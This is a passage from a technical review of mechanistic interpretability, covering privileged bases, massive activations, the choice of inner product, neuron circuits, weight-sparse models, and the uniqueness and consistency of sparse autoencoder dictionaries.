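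They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. The outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the layers computed in when all the layers shared one rotation, but nearly vanished when each read and write had its own. So the outliers seem to depend on many layers working in the same coordinates, but the model's performance doesn't depend on the outliers lining up with any axes.

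That left Adam, the optimiser, which updates the weights during training. Adam rescales each weight's update according to the size of that weight's recent gradients, so its steps depend on the axes. If the gradient is $(3, 4)$, Adam's first step goes along $(1, 1)$. In the rotated axes from the earlier example, the same gradient is $(5, 0)$ and the step goes along $(1, 0)$, which is a different direction. Plain gradient descent takes the same step in both cases.

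Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimizer causes the privileged basis in the residual stream, but said they hadn't proved it. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus later trained a model with stochastic gradient descent, which, unlike Adam, doesn't rescale each weight's update separately. They found no privileged basis in the model's residual stream. The model had only 12 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories, so a larger replication would be useful.

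### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined even more extreme values, single entries of the residual stream that exceed 100 and are around 1,000 or more times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. Each input had at most four such entries, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533 and at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. The coordinates did not overlap with the outlier coordinates under Dettmers's definition.

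Setting these four numbers to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75% and made its predictions of ordinary text useless. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%. The model needs these numbers but doesn't need them to vary with the text, so they work like the constant $b$ in $Wx + b$.

Sun and colleagues traced this constant to attention. A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when there is nothing useful to attend to. In the layers after massive activations appear, heads direct most of their attention to the tokens that carry them, and those tokens contribute nearly the same vector everywhere. When Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model whose heads could attend to a learned constant, it performed as well as the standard model and had no massive activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026)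 report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that within a given model, the same single coordinate in the input to one MLP always determines whether a token develops massive activations.

So massive activations compensate for something the architecture lacks, but they carry almost no information about the text. Ordinary outlier coordinates, by contrast, may carry such information. Their alignment with the axes looks like a by-product of training, but a direction can carry content whether or not it lies along an axis. One exploratory forum post, *finding the uncertainty vector in gpt2 scale transformers*, links an unusual coordinate to the model's uncertainty. If that link is right, rotating the model would spread the information over all the coordinates without losing any of it.

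### Angles depend on an inner product

Large coordinates can make cosine similarity misleading. This measure, the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, is often used by researchers to judge how related two representations are. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which a few coordinates, with values up to 3,000, dominated such measures. Suppose two activations share an entry of 3,000, and their remaining entries form perpendicular vectors of length 50. The activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9997, although they have nothing else in common.

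Removing such coordinates leaves the deeper problem that an angle is only defined relative to an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors. The general form is $\langle u, v\rangle_M = u^T M v$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The dot product is the case $M = I$. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) asked which inner product makes geometric comparisons meaningful in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

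The model's predictions don't settle this. Its logits are dot products between the final activation $\lambda$ and the token vectors $\gamma$ in the unembedding. For any invertible matrix $A$, we can replace $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-T}\lambda$ (the inverse of $A$, transposed, times $\lambda$), and every logit stays the same:

$$(A^{-T}\lambda)^T (A\gamma) = \lambda^T A^{-1} A \gamma = \lambda^T\gamma .$$

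Here are three descriptions of the same predictions:

| First token | Second token | Final activation | Logits | Angle between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 3) | 2, 3 | 90° |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2, 3 | 45° |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (2, 5) | 2, 3 | 135° |

The two tokens look unrelated, similar or opposed, depending on the description, so a cosine similarity between token vectors isn't evidence about meaning until someone justifies the inner product.

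Park and colleagues justify their choice of inner product by requiring the directions of causally separable concepts to be perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if one can change without the other. For example, a word's language can change while its grammatical number stays fixed. Park and colleagues obtain a concept's direction by averaging the differences between pairs of words that differ only in that concept. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), this inner product links the directions that probes read with the directions that steer the model.

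This is a reasonable convention, but it depends on people's judgement about which concepts are separable, so it can't reveal structure that existed before anyone chose the concepts. The evidence for it is also disputed. In a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and co-authors tested related predictions on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. But right angles are weak evidence in a space with thousands of dimensions, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of both papers, reports that the predicted shapes and right angles appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't.

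There is less freedom in the middle of the network. Normalisation divides by the Euclidean length, so stretching the axes would change the model. Rotations are still allowed, but they preserve angles. The angle between two directions in the stream therefore has a definite value, though it doesn't necessarily measure how related their meanings are. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

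The product of a reading vector and a writing vector, $b_i \cdot a_j$, stays the same under the change above, so the interference between features is a fact about the model. The angle between two writing vectors is not, because it depends on the choice of inner product. For any set of up to $d$ linearly independent feature vectors, such as the "cat" and "happy" vectors from earlier, some inner product makes them all perpendicular. With more than $d$ features, no inner product can.

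### The case for neurons

If neurons are the only axes that the architecture privileges, researchers should test how well neurons work as features before learning new directions. Much of the field skipped this step. Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE latents often used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the matrix $W_2$ has mixed the neurons together. Those coordinates are arbitrary by the rotation argument.

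Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a behaviour. The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They scored each unit in Llama 3.1 8B by its estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-scoring ones, and fixed the rest at their average values. They then measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

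where $m$ is how much higher the correct verb form's logit is than the wrong one's, and "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With a better method of estimating each unit's effect, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and holding those neurons at fixed values removed nearly all of the behaviour. Circuits of SAE latents required about the same number of units. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results.

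They also asked the chat version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing "Texas" made the model name other states' capitals. For most of 50 such questions, one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

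This is strong evidence that neurons are useful units, and it undermines the claim that circuits need a learned dictionary to be small. It is weaker evidence that neurons are the model's features, because the few neurons that matter for one task may each do something else in other tasks. For example, the "say Austin" group includes a neuron whose description is words ending in "un". That neuron probably helps with "Austin", but it doesn't represent the concept of Austin.

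### Models trained to be sparse

Another approach is to change the model so that its axes line up with features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Sparsity makes the residual coordinates special, because a rotation would mix the rows and columns of the weight matrices and fill in the zeros.

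They wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the matching single or double quotation mark needs 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

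The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the surviving weights can be explained individually, which isn't true in dense models.

But the search for circuits can mislead. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reproduced the main result on three natural-language tasks, though less clearly on one. The post also tried the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 units reached over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 units for the real task of choosing the right pronoun. In another test, many of the circuits failed on prompts that the full model mostly got right.

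The search had found ways to produce the answers by deleting the right units, which isn't the same as finding how the model produces them. The author set deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which may be more faithful. One commenter suspects that circuits of neurons in ordinary models have the same problem, but hasn't checked.

It is harder to know how well findings from sparse models apply to ordinary ones. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging over all the previous tokens. They correctly predicted that very long lists would therefore cause the model to make errors. Such lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar method.

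Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

These results suggest that sparse models can reveal methods that ordinary models share, but they don't show that ordinary models have the same units. The dense model's weights aren't sparse, so the axes of its stream remain as arbitrary as before, and the quotation-mark channel corresponds to a direction that the bridge learned. As Gao and colleagues note, the bridge is a kind of SAE, with the sparse model's channels as its latents. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than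 dense models of the same ability, and on harder tasks their units still mix several concepts.

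## Whether sparsity singles out one dictionary

The architecture does not single out particular directions in the residual stream, so researchers often rely on sparsity to do so. They argue that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, and that a sum of few enough directions can be decomposed in only one way. If both claims are true, a method that reconstructs the activations from few enough directions must find the model's own list, and nobody needs to judge which features make sense. Mathematicians have proved several versions of the uniqueness claim, each under certain conditions, but it is much less clear that language models meet those conditions.

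### If the dictionary is known

The easier problem is to find which directions are active when the dictionary is already known. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) studies how to find the sparsest way to write a vector with a given dictionary. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews when the sparsest representation is unique.

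The basic result uses the dictionary's spark, which is the size of the smallest group of its directions that can sum to zero with nonzero weights. If two different codes produce the same activation, subtracting one from the other gives such a sum, so the two codes must have at least as many active entries between them as the spark. A code with fewer active entries than half the spark is therefore sparser than any other code for the same activation.

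In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, any three feature vectors are linearly dependent but no two are, so the spark, the size of the smallest linearly dependent set, is 3. A code is therefore guaranteed to be the sparsest only if it has one active feature. When features 1 and 3 are equally active, the sparsest code wrongly uses feature 2 alone.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary would take far too long, but the largest overlap between two directions, $\mu$, gives a lower bound. Suppose a weighted sum of $p$ unit vectors were zero, and take the vector with the largest weight. The others would have to cancel it, but each can cancel at most a fraction $\mu$ of it, so $(p-1)\mu$ must be at least 1. The spark is therefore at least $1 + 1/\mu$, and a code with $k$ active features is the sparsest if

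$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound on overlaps from the discussion of superposition gives $\mu \geq 0.0151$. The guarantee covers at most 33 active features, and only if the directions are spread out as evenly as possible. Among 65,536 random directions, the largest overlap would be about 0.1, which lowers the limit to 5, and a single pair with an overlap of 0.5 lowers it to 1.

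These limits are worst-case, so they must hold for every combination of active features. Bruckstein and colleagues compare them with typical behaviour in a random dictionary of 200 directions in 100 dimensions. The largest overlap was 0.424, so the formula's guarantee applies only to codes with one active feature. They then tested two standard algorithms on random sparse codes. Matching pursuit adds one direction at a time, and basis pursuit minimises the total strength of the active entries, much as the SAE's penalty does. Both reliably found the right code with up to 26 active features.

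For large random dictionaries, basis pursuit usually succeeds up to about $d/(2\ln(m/d))$ active features, where $m$ is the number of directions and $d$ the number of dimensions. That is roughly 740 in the example with 65,536 directions, compared with the worst-case 33. But this result assumes random directions, and the simulations also chose the active features at random. In a language model, "Paris" and "France" probably occur together and may well have overlapping directions, so the true limit could be much lower than 740.

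SAEs also never rebuild activations exactly. If a code $z$ with $k$ active features comes within $\delta$ of the activation, then the sparsest code $z'$ that comes equally close satisfies

$$\lVert z' - z\rVert^2 \leq \frac{4\delta^2}{1 - \mu(2k-1)} .$$

With $\mu = 0.0151$ and 20 active features, the two codes can differ by up to 3.1 times the reconstruction error. With 33 active features, they can differ by up to about 15 times the error, so the guarantee becomes weak before it stops applying.

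### If the dictionary is unknown

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove that the dictionary can also be unique. They assume that a dictionary of $m$ directions generated the data with at most $k$ active at a time, and that no two codes this sparse produce the same activation. If the data are varied enough, any other dictionary of $m$ directions that reconstructs them exactly, with at most $k$ active at a time, contains the same directions, except possibly for their order and scale.

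To see why, suppose that "blue" and "square" are active together in varying amounts, so their combined activations fill a plane. A rival dictionary has a limited number of feature pairs, so given enough activations from this plane, it must use the same pair for two activations that point in different directions. That pair then spans the same plane. This also holds for the plane of "blue" and "circle". The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction for "blue". So a feature can be identified because it appears in varying amounts and alongside different features.

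The theorem requires activations that cover many combinations of features. One version requires $k+1$ random activations for every possible set of $k$ features. With six features and two active at a time, there are 15 sets, so 45 activations are enough. With 65,536 features and 33 active at a time, there are about $10^{122}$ sets, whereas Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion activations.

These numbers are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites results for random codes that need far fewer samples. With $r$ directions and up to about $\sqrt r$ active, roughly $r \log r$ samples are enough, or about 34,000 for $r = 4{,}096$ if we ignore constants. But the method behind these results doesn't handle overcomplete dictionaries, which superposition requires.

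Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that the data needn't contain every combination of features. It is enough that, for each feature, no other feature appears in all the combinations that contain it, and as few as $m$ combinations can satisfy this. Their theorem also allows noise, and the error in the recovered directions grows in proportion to the noise. Their proof still uses an enormous number of activations, but in small simulations a fraction of that number was usually enough.

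Both theorems describe dictionaries that fit the data and don't show that training will find one.

### Blue squares

Leask and colleagues use a version of the coloured-shapes example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination.

Suppose the six features have perpendicular directions, and a blue square contains "blue" and "square" at strength 1. As with the activation $(1, 1)$ earlier, the penalty is $2\lambda$ with two separate latents and $1.41\lambda$ with one combined latent. Both SAEs reconstruct all nine objects perfectly, but the combined latents are sparser whether we count active latents or add up their strengths. This is also true when the directions overlap. If "blue" and "square" have a dot product of $c$, the combined latent has strength $\sqrt{2+2c}$,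 which is below 2 unless the two directions are identical.

The example doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorems, because it breaks two of their conditions. Every blue square produces the same activation, so the data contain nine points instead of the nine planes the proof requires. The rival dictionary is also larger than the original. Garfinkle and Hillar have to limit the rival's size, because a dictionary with one entry per activation can always describe each activation with a single entry. If each of $m$ features belongs to $r$ sets, their theorem covers dictionaries with fewer than $mr/(r-1)$ entries, which is fewer than nine for six features that each belong to three sets. If the strengths also vary enough, the theorem guarantees that a dictionary with seven entries contains at least four of the original six directions, and one with eight entries contains at least two.

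The problem with the standard penalty remains when the strengths vary. Suppose an SAE has room for all 15 latents, and an object contains "blue" at strength 1 and "square" at 0.5. The penalty is $1.5\lambda$ if the SAE uses those two latents, but only $1.21\lambda$ if it rebuilds the same activation from "blue square" at 0.707 and "blue" at 0.5. Both codes have two active latents, so counting active latents doesn't favor either.

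A limited dictionary size discourages latents that represent combinations of attributes, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Three attributes with ten values each need 30 separate latents or 1,000 combined ones. How atomic the latents are therefore depends partly on the dictionary size researchers choose. One response is to look for the smallest dictionary that works. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves an identifiability result for the minimal set of features when their number is unknown. In the example above, this standard favors the 30 separate latents.

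### Features that depend on each other

Limiting the dictionary's size doesn't single out one dictionary when one feature implies another. For example, every text about poodles is also about dogs. Suppose "dog" is represented by $(1, 0)$ and "poodle" adds $(0, 1)$, so a text about a poodle produces $(1, 1)$. An SAE could learn these two directions, or it could learn $(1, 0)$ for other dogs and $(0.707, 0.707)$ for poodles. Both dictionaries have two entries and reconstruct every activation exactly. But the second has a lower penalty on poodle texts because they activate one latent instead of two, as with the blue square. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply, because every set of active features that contains "poodle" also contains "dog".

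Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, make a similar assumption. For each feature, two independently chosen activations must have some chance of sharing that feature and no other. Two features that always occur together violate this assumption, and no amount of such data could separate them.

A single feature that is always active, such as one that tracks a token's position, violates the assumption for all the other features, because any two activations share it. If its strength never changes, the SAE's bias can absorb it. If its strength varies, the directions of the other features become ambiguous. Suppose the always-active feature has strength $t$ along $(1, 0)$ and another feature has strength $z$ along $(0, 1)$. A second dictionary that replaces $(0, 1)$ with $(0.6, 0.8)$ can reconstruct the same activation with strengths $t - 0.75z$ and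 $1.25z$. For $t = 3$ and $z = 2$, these are 1.5 and 2.5. Two latents are still active, but the total strength falls from 5 to 4. As long as $t$ is large enough, an SAE can therefore lower its penalty by tilting its other latents toward the always-active direction.

### What the autoencoder assumes

Choosing an SAE adds further assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) presents SAE design and the geometry of concepts as parts of one question, and the formulas show some of the connection.

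In a ReLU SAE, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can detect a feature exactly only if such a boundary separates activations with the feature from those without it. The sparsity penalty also lowers the estimated strength of each feature. For a single feature of strength $z$, the estimate $f \ge 0$ that minimises $(z - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $z - \lambda/2$, or zero if the feature is weaker than $\lambda/2$.

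A TopK SAE avoids the penalty by keeping only the $k$ largest latent activations, but it allows the same number of features for a line break as for the last word of a legal argument. The choice of $k$ can also determine how atomic the latents are. With $k = 1$, an SAE needs a latent for each combination of colour and shape to reconstruct the coloured shapes, whereas with $k = 2$ it can use separate latents for colours and shapes.

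Neither design allows negative strengths. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained SAEs therefore often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. An exactly opposite pair has an overlap of size 1, so the guarantee based on $\mu$ doesn't cover even one active feature. Nelson and colleagues instead use AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ readings largest in absolute value and lets them be negative, so one latent can replace the pair. That makes sense when the pair represents the two poles of one property. But in the toy models of superposition, some features that merely never occurred together also had opposite directions, and AbsTopK could merge two such features into one.

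An SAE's encoder may also be too simple. It makes only one pass, with a matrix multiplication and a cutoff, while matching pursuit picks a direction, subtracts its contribution and repeats on the remainder. Nelson and colleagues argue that one pass may not find the right sparse code even when the dictionary is correct.

They also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has a continuous alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. The object with "blue" at 1 and "square" at 0.5 shows how this can happen. With all 15 latents and $k = 2$, a TopK SAE has two exact codes for it, and nothing favors either one.

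To rule this out, Nelson and colleagues adapt a condition from compressed sensing called restricted isometry,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \leq \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \leq (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions and $z$ is a sparse code. A small $\delta$ means that directions active together are nearly perpendicular. The usual condition must hold for every possible set of $k$ latents, which is impractical to check. Their version covers only the latents that are active in either of two observed codes, so researchers can measure it in a trained SAE. They prove that it makes the codes nearly identifiable, and report that their modified SAE has lower reconstruction error and is more stable than a standard TopK SAE.

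They use "identifiable" to mean that separate training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and codes. They call this a prerequisite for finding the true features, but it isn't sufficient, because every run of a nine-latent SAE could learn the same nine coloured shapes. Their condition does distinguish the two dictionaries in that example, since $\delta$ is 0 for the six latents that represent colours and shapes separately and 0.5 for the nine that combine them. But this works only because the example gave colours and shapes perpendicular directions, and a model's real features may not be perpendicular.

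*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an ordinary SAE can recover the true features as they become so rare that almost no activation has more than one. The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. This restriction is severe because a space with $d$ dimensions has room for at most $2d$ such directions. In 4,096 dimensions that is 8,192 features, far fewer than the superposition hypothesis is meant to allow.

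### Description length

An alternative to counting active latents is description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the dictionary and then every activation. By this criterion, the best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits in total. The total includes the bits for storing the dictionary and for recording which latents are active, which a count of active latents leaves out.

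For the coloured shapes, naming one of nine equally common latents takes $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. Naming two of six takes $\log_2 15 = 3.91$ bits if any pair is allowed. But if the sender and receiver agree in advance that every object has one colour and one shape, it takes $2\log_2 3 = 3.17$ bits, the same as with nine latents. The six-latent dictionary itself takes fewer bits to send because it has three fewer directions, which saves 196,608 bits if each direction has 4,096 entries of 16 bits.

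With the agreement, the six separate latents always give the shorter description. Without it, the nine combined latents use 0.74 fewer bits per object, and their total description becomes shorter after about 267,000 objects, which is a tiny dataset for SAE training. Description length therefore corrects the bias toward combined latents only if the coding scheme already reflects how colours and shapes go together.

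Description length doesn't single out one dictionary in the poodle example. Both dictionaries have two directions and distinguish the same texts, so their description lengths are equal when each uses the best possible coding scheme.

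## What sparse autoencoders find when they are compared

The uniqueness theorems rest on conditions that nobody can check directly in a language model, because that would require already knowing its features. But if the conditions hold and SAEs work as hoped, SAEs trained in slightly different ways should learn the same latents, which is easier to test. To test the three requirements for canonical units, researchers can compare training runs (uniqueness), compare dictionary sizes (completeness), and try to break latents into parts (atomicity).

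### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE begins training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

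Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder directions, and called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%.

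Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner fired on fragments of longer words. Latents that appeared in more SAEs had better explanations on average, but any single run still missed some interpretable latents.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of latents appeared in only one of the nine SAEs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in another SAE, that share would be only about 1%. So some latents recur often, while others almost never do. The share found in only one SAE fell slowly as they added more SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

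Overlap also depends on how researchers train the SAEs. It fell with more latents and with more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Leask and colleagues used the standard penalty, which probably helps explain why they found a match for 94% of latents between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Their criterion was also looser, requiring only a decoder similarity above 0.7 with some latent in the other SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, notes that such differences in set-up complicate conclusions about SAEs in general.

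The latents an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Even the SAE trained on the least data preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference, so two dictionaries can do almost equally well on this measure with hardly any latents in common.

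In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat consistency as a goal and measure it routinely. With suitable architectural choices, their TopK SAEs scored 0.80 on a measure that averages the similarity of paired latents. This score isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's percentages, because an average of 0.80 could mean that 60% of the pairs are identical and the other 40% have a similarity of 0.5, below the 0.7 cut-off.

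Archetypal SAEs, first proposed for vision models, improve consistency by requiring every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations. But as with the nine coloured shapes, agreement between runs doesn't show that the directions are the model's own. Song and colleagues have a better argument for treating consistency as evidence. On synthetic data with known features, their consistency score tracks how well an SAE recovers those features. Whether the score does so in language models depends on how closely their activations resemble the synthetic data.

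### Features that keep coming back

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs should differ even if a true dictionary exists. It may contain far more features than an SAE has latents, so each SAE can recover only some of them. They prove that, under their assumptions, an SAE with the right sparsity and a nearly optimal loss recovers the most common ones. If $p_i$ is the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, and the features are numbered from most to least common, an SAE with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ whenever

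$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_j .$$

The sum is the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit, and the constant $C$ doesn't depend on the size of either dictionary. A larger SAE leaves less out, so the guarantee covers more features. It doesn't cover rare features, and different runs might recover different ones.

If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guarantee covers only on the order of $\sqrt m$ features, or about 360 for an SAE with $m = 131{,}072$ latents. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more.

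Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (a similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. Pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on different collections of text, shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Its directions overlapped by at most 15% across collections.

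A similarity of 0.7 can be misleading, though. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions, a "blue square" latent has a similarity of 0.707 with each of them. All six latents of an SAE that represents colours and shapes separately could have matches in an SAE that has only the nine combinations. Comparing when latents fire is a better test here, because the correlation between "blue" and "blue square" is only 0.5 if the nine objects are equally common. Peng and colleagues also made this comparison, and 60% of latents for one model and 66% for the other still had a match in every larger SAE.

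This is good evidence that some latents don't depend on the size of the dictionary. But it comes from embeddings of whole texts and might not carry over to the residual stream, where every token has its own vector. Paulo and Belrose's results partly fit the theory. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine SAEs, but some latents without a match also fired often.

The unstable latents could also have a different origin. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Gerasimov and co-authors, who found that latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. It is as if different runs found the same plane but described it with different axes. If the model has no preferred axes in that plane, there would be none for further training to converge on.

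### Comparing models, trained and random

Finding the same features in different models could also be evidence for a true set of features. The hypothesis that different models develop similar features is called universality. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a weaker version, that the spatial relations among one model's latents are similar to those among another's.

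They paired latents whose activity correlated most on the same tokens. They then removed pairs that fired mainly on things like punctuation or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. To compare how the remaining latents were arranged, they used SVCCA, which measures how well linear combinations of the coordinates in one space correlate with those in the other.

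The middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents. A stricter measure based on distances between latents gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. Groups of latents with related meanings often scored well too. For example, 24 latents for emotions in two Pythia models scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairs.

These scores make it unlikely that SAEs divide up the space arbitrarily, but they cover only the 20% of pairs that passed the filters, and a correlation of 0.1 was enough to pass. Lan and colleagues say they don't test whether their latents are true features.

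Some apparent structure might come from the text rather than from anything the models learned. Heap and co-authors (2025) tested this by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. Lan and colleagues report that the resulting latents were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, though they tended to respond to single tokens rather than abstract concepts. Even a random network gives each token a distinctive vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for "lion" when the network has learned nothing about lions. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned.

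Good reconstruction is weak evidence too. Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on Pythia 70M. These explained 70% to 82% of the variance in the trained model's activations and 63% to 80% after the researchers randomised every layer except the token embeddings.

Only about 1% of pairs between the SAEs of the trained and randomised models passed the filters, and their similarity scores were very low. So the similarity between trained models doesn't seem to come from the text alone. But this control is less clear than it looks, because these SAEs had relatively little training, and only 2% to 4% of pairs passed in other experiments with such SAEs.

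### What smaller dictionaries miss

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768.

In the simplest version, they add one latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Let $e$ be the smaller SAE's error on some activation and $v$ the vector that the new latent contributes. The squared error then changes by

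$$\lVert e - v\rVert^2 - \lVert e\rVert^2 = \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2\, e \cdot v .$$

The addition helps only if $e \cdot v$ is more than half of $\lVert v\rVert^2$. For example, if the smaller SAE has no latent for a feature, its error contains that feature's contribution and the new latent removes it. If the smaller SAE already represents the feature, adding the latent counts it twice and the error grows. Leask and colleagues call latents that reduce the error "novel latents" and the others "reconstruction latents", because the others mostly rebuild what the smaller SAE already represents.

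Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by their highest decoder similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2, they called a latent novel if this similarity was below 0.7. For Gemma, they lowered the cut-off to 0.4, because similarity predicted the change in error differently in that model.

The 1,536-latent GPT-2 SAE had 657 novel latents compared with the 768-latent one. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, a little over half the difference between the two SAEs. Leask and colleagues then swapped groups of latents in the smaller SAE for the matching reconstruction latents, turning it into the larger SAE step by step. They repeated the process up to 12,288 latents.

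| Latents | Average number active | Squared error | Reduction from the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

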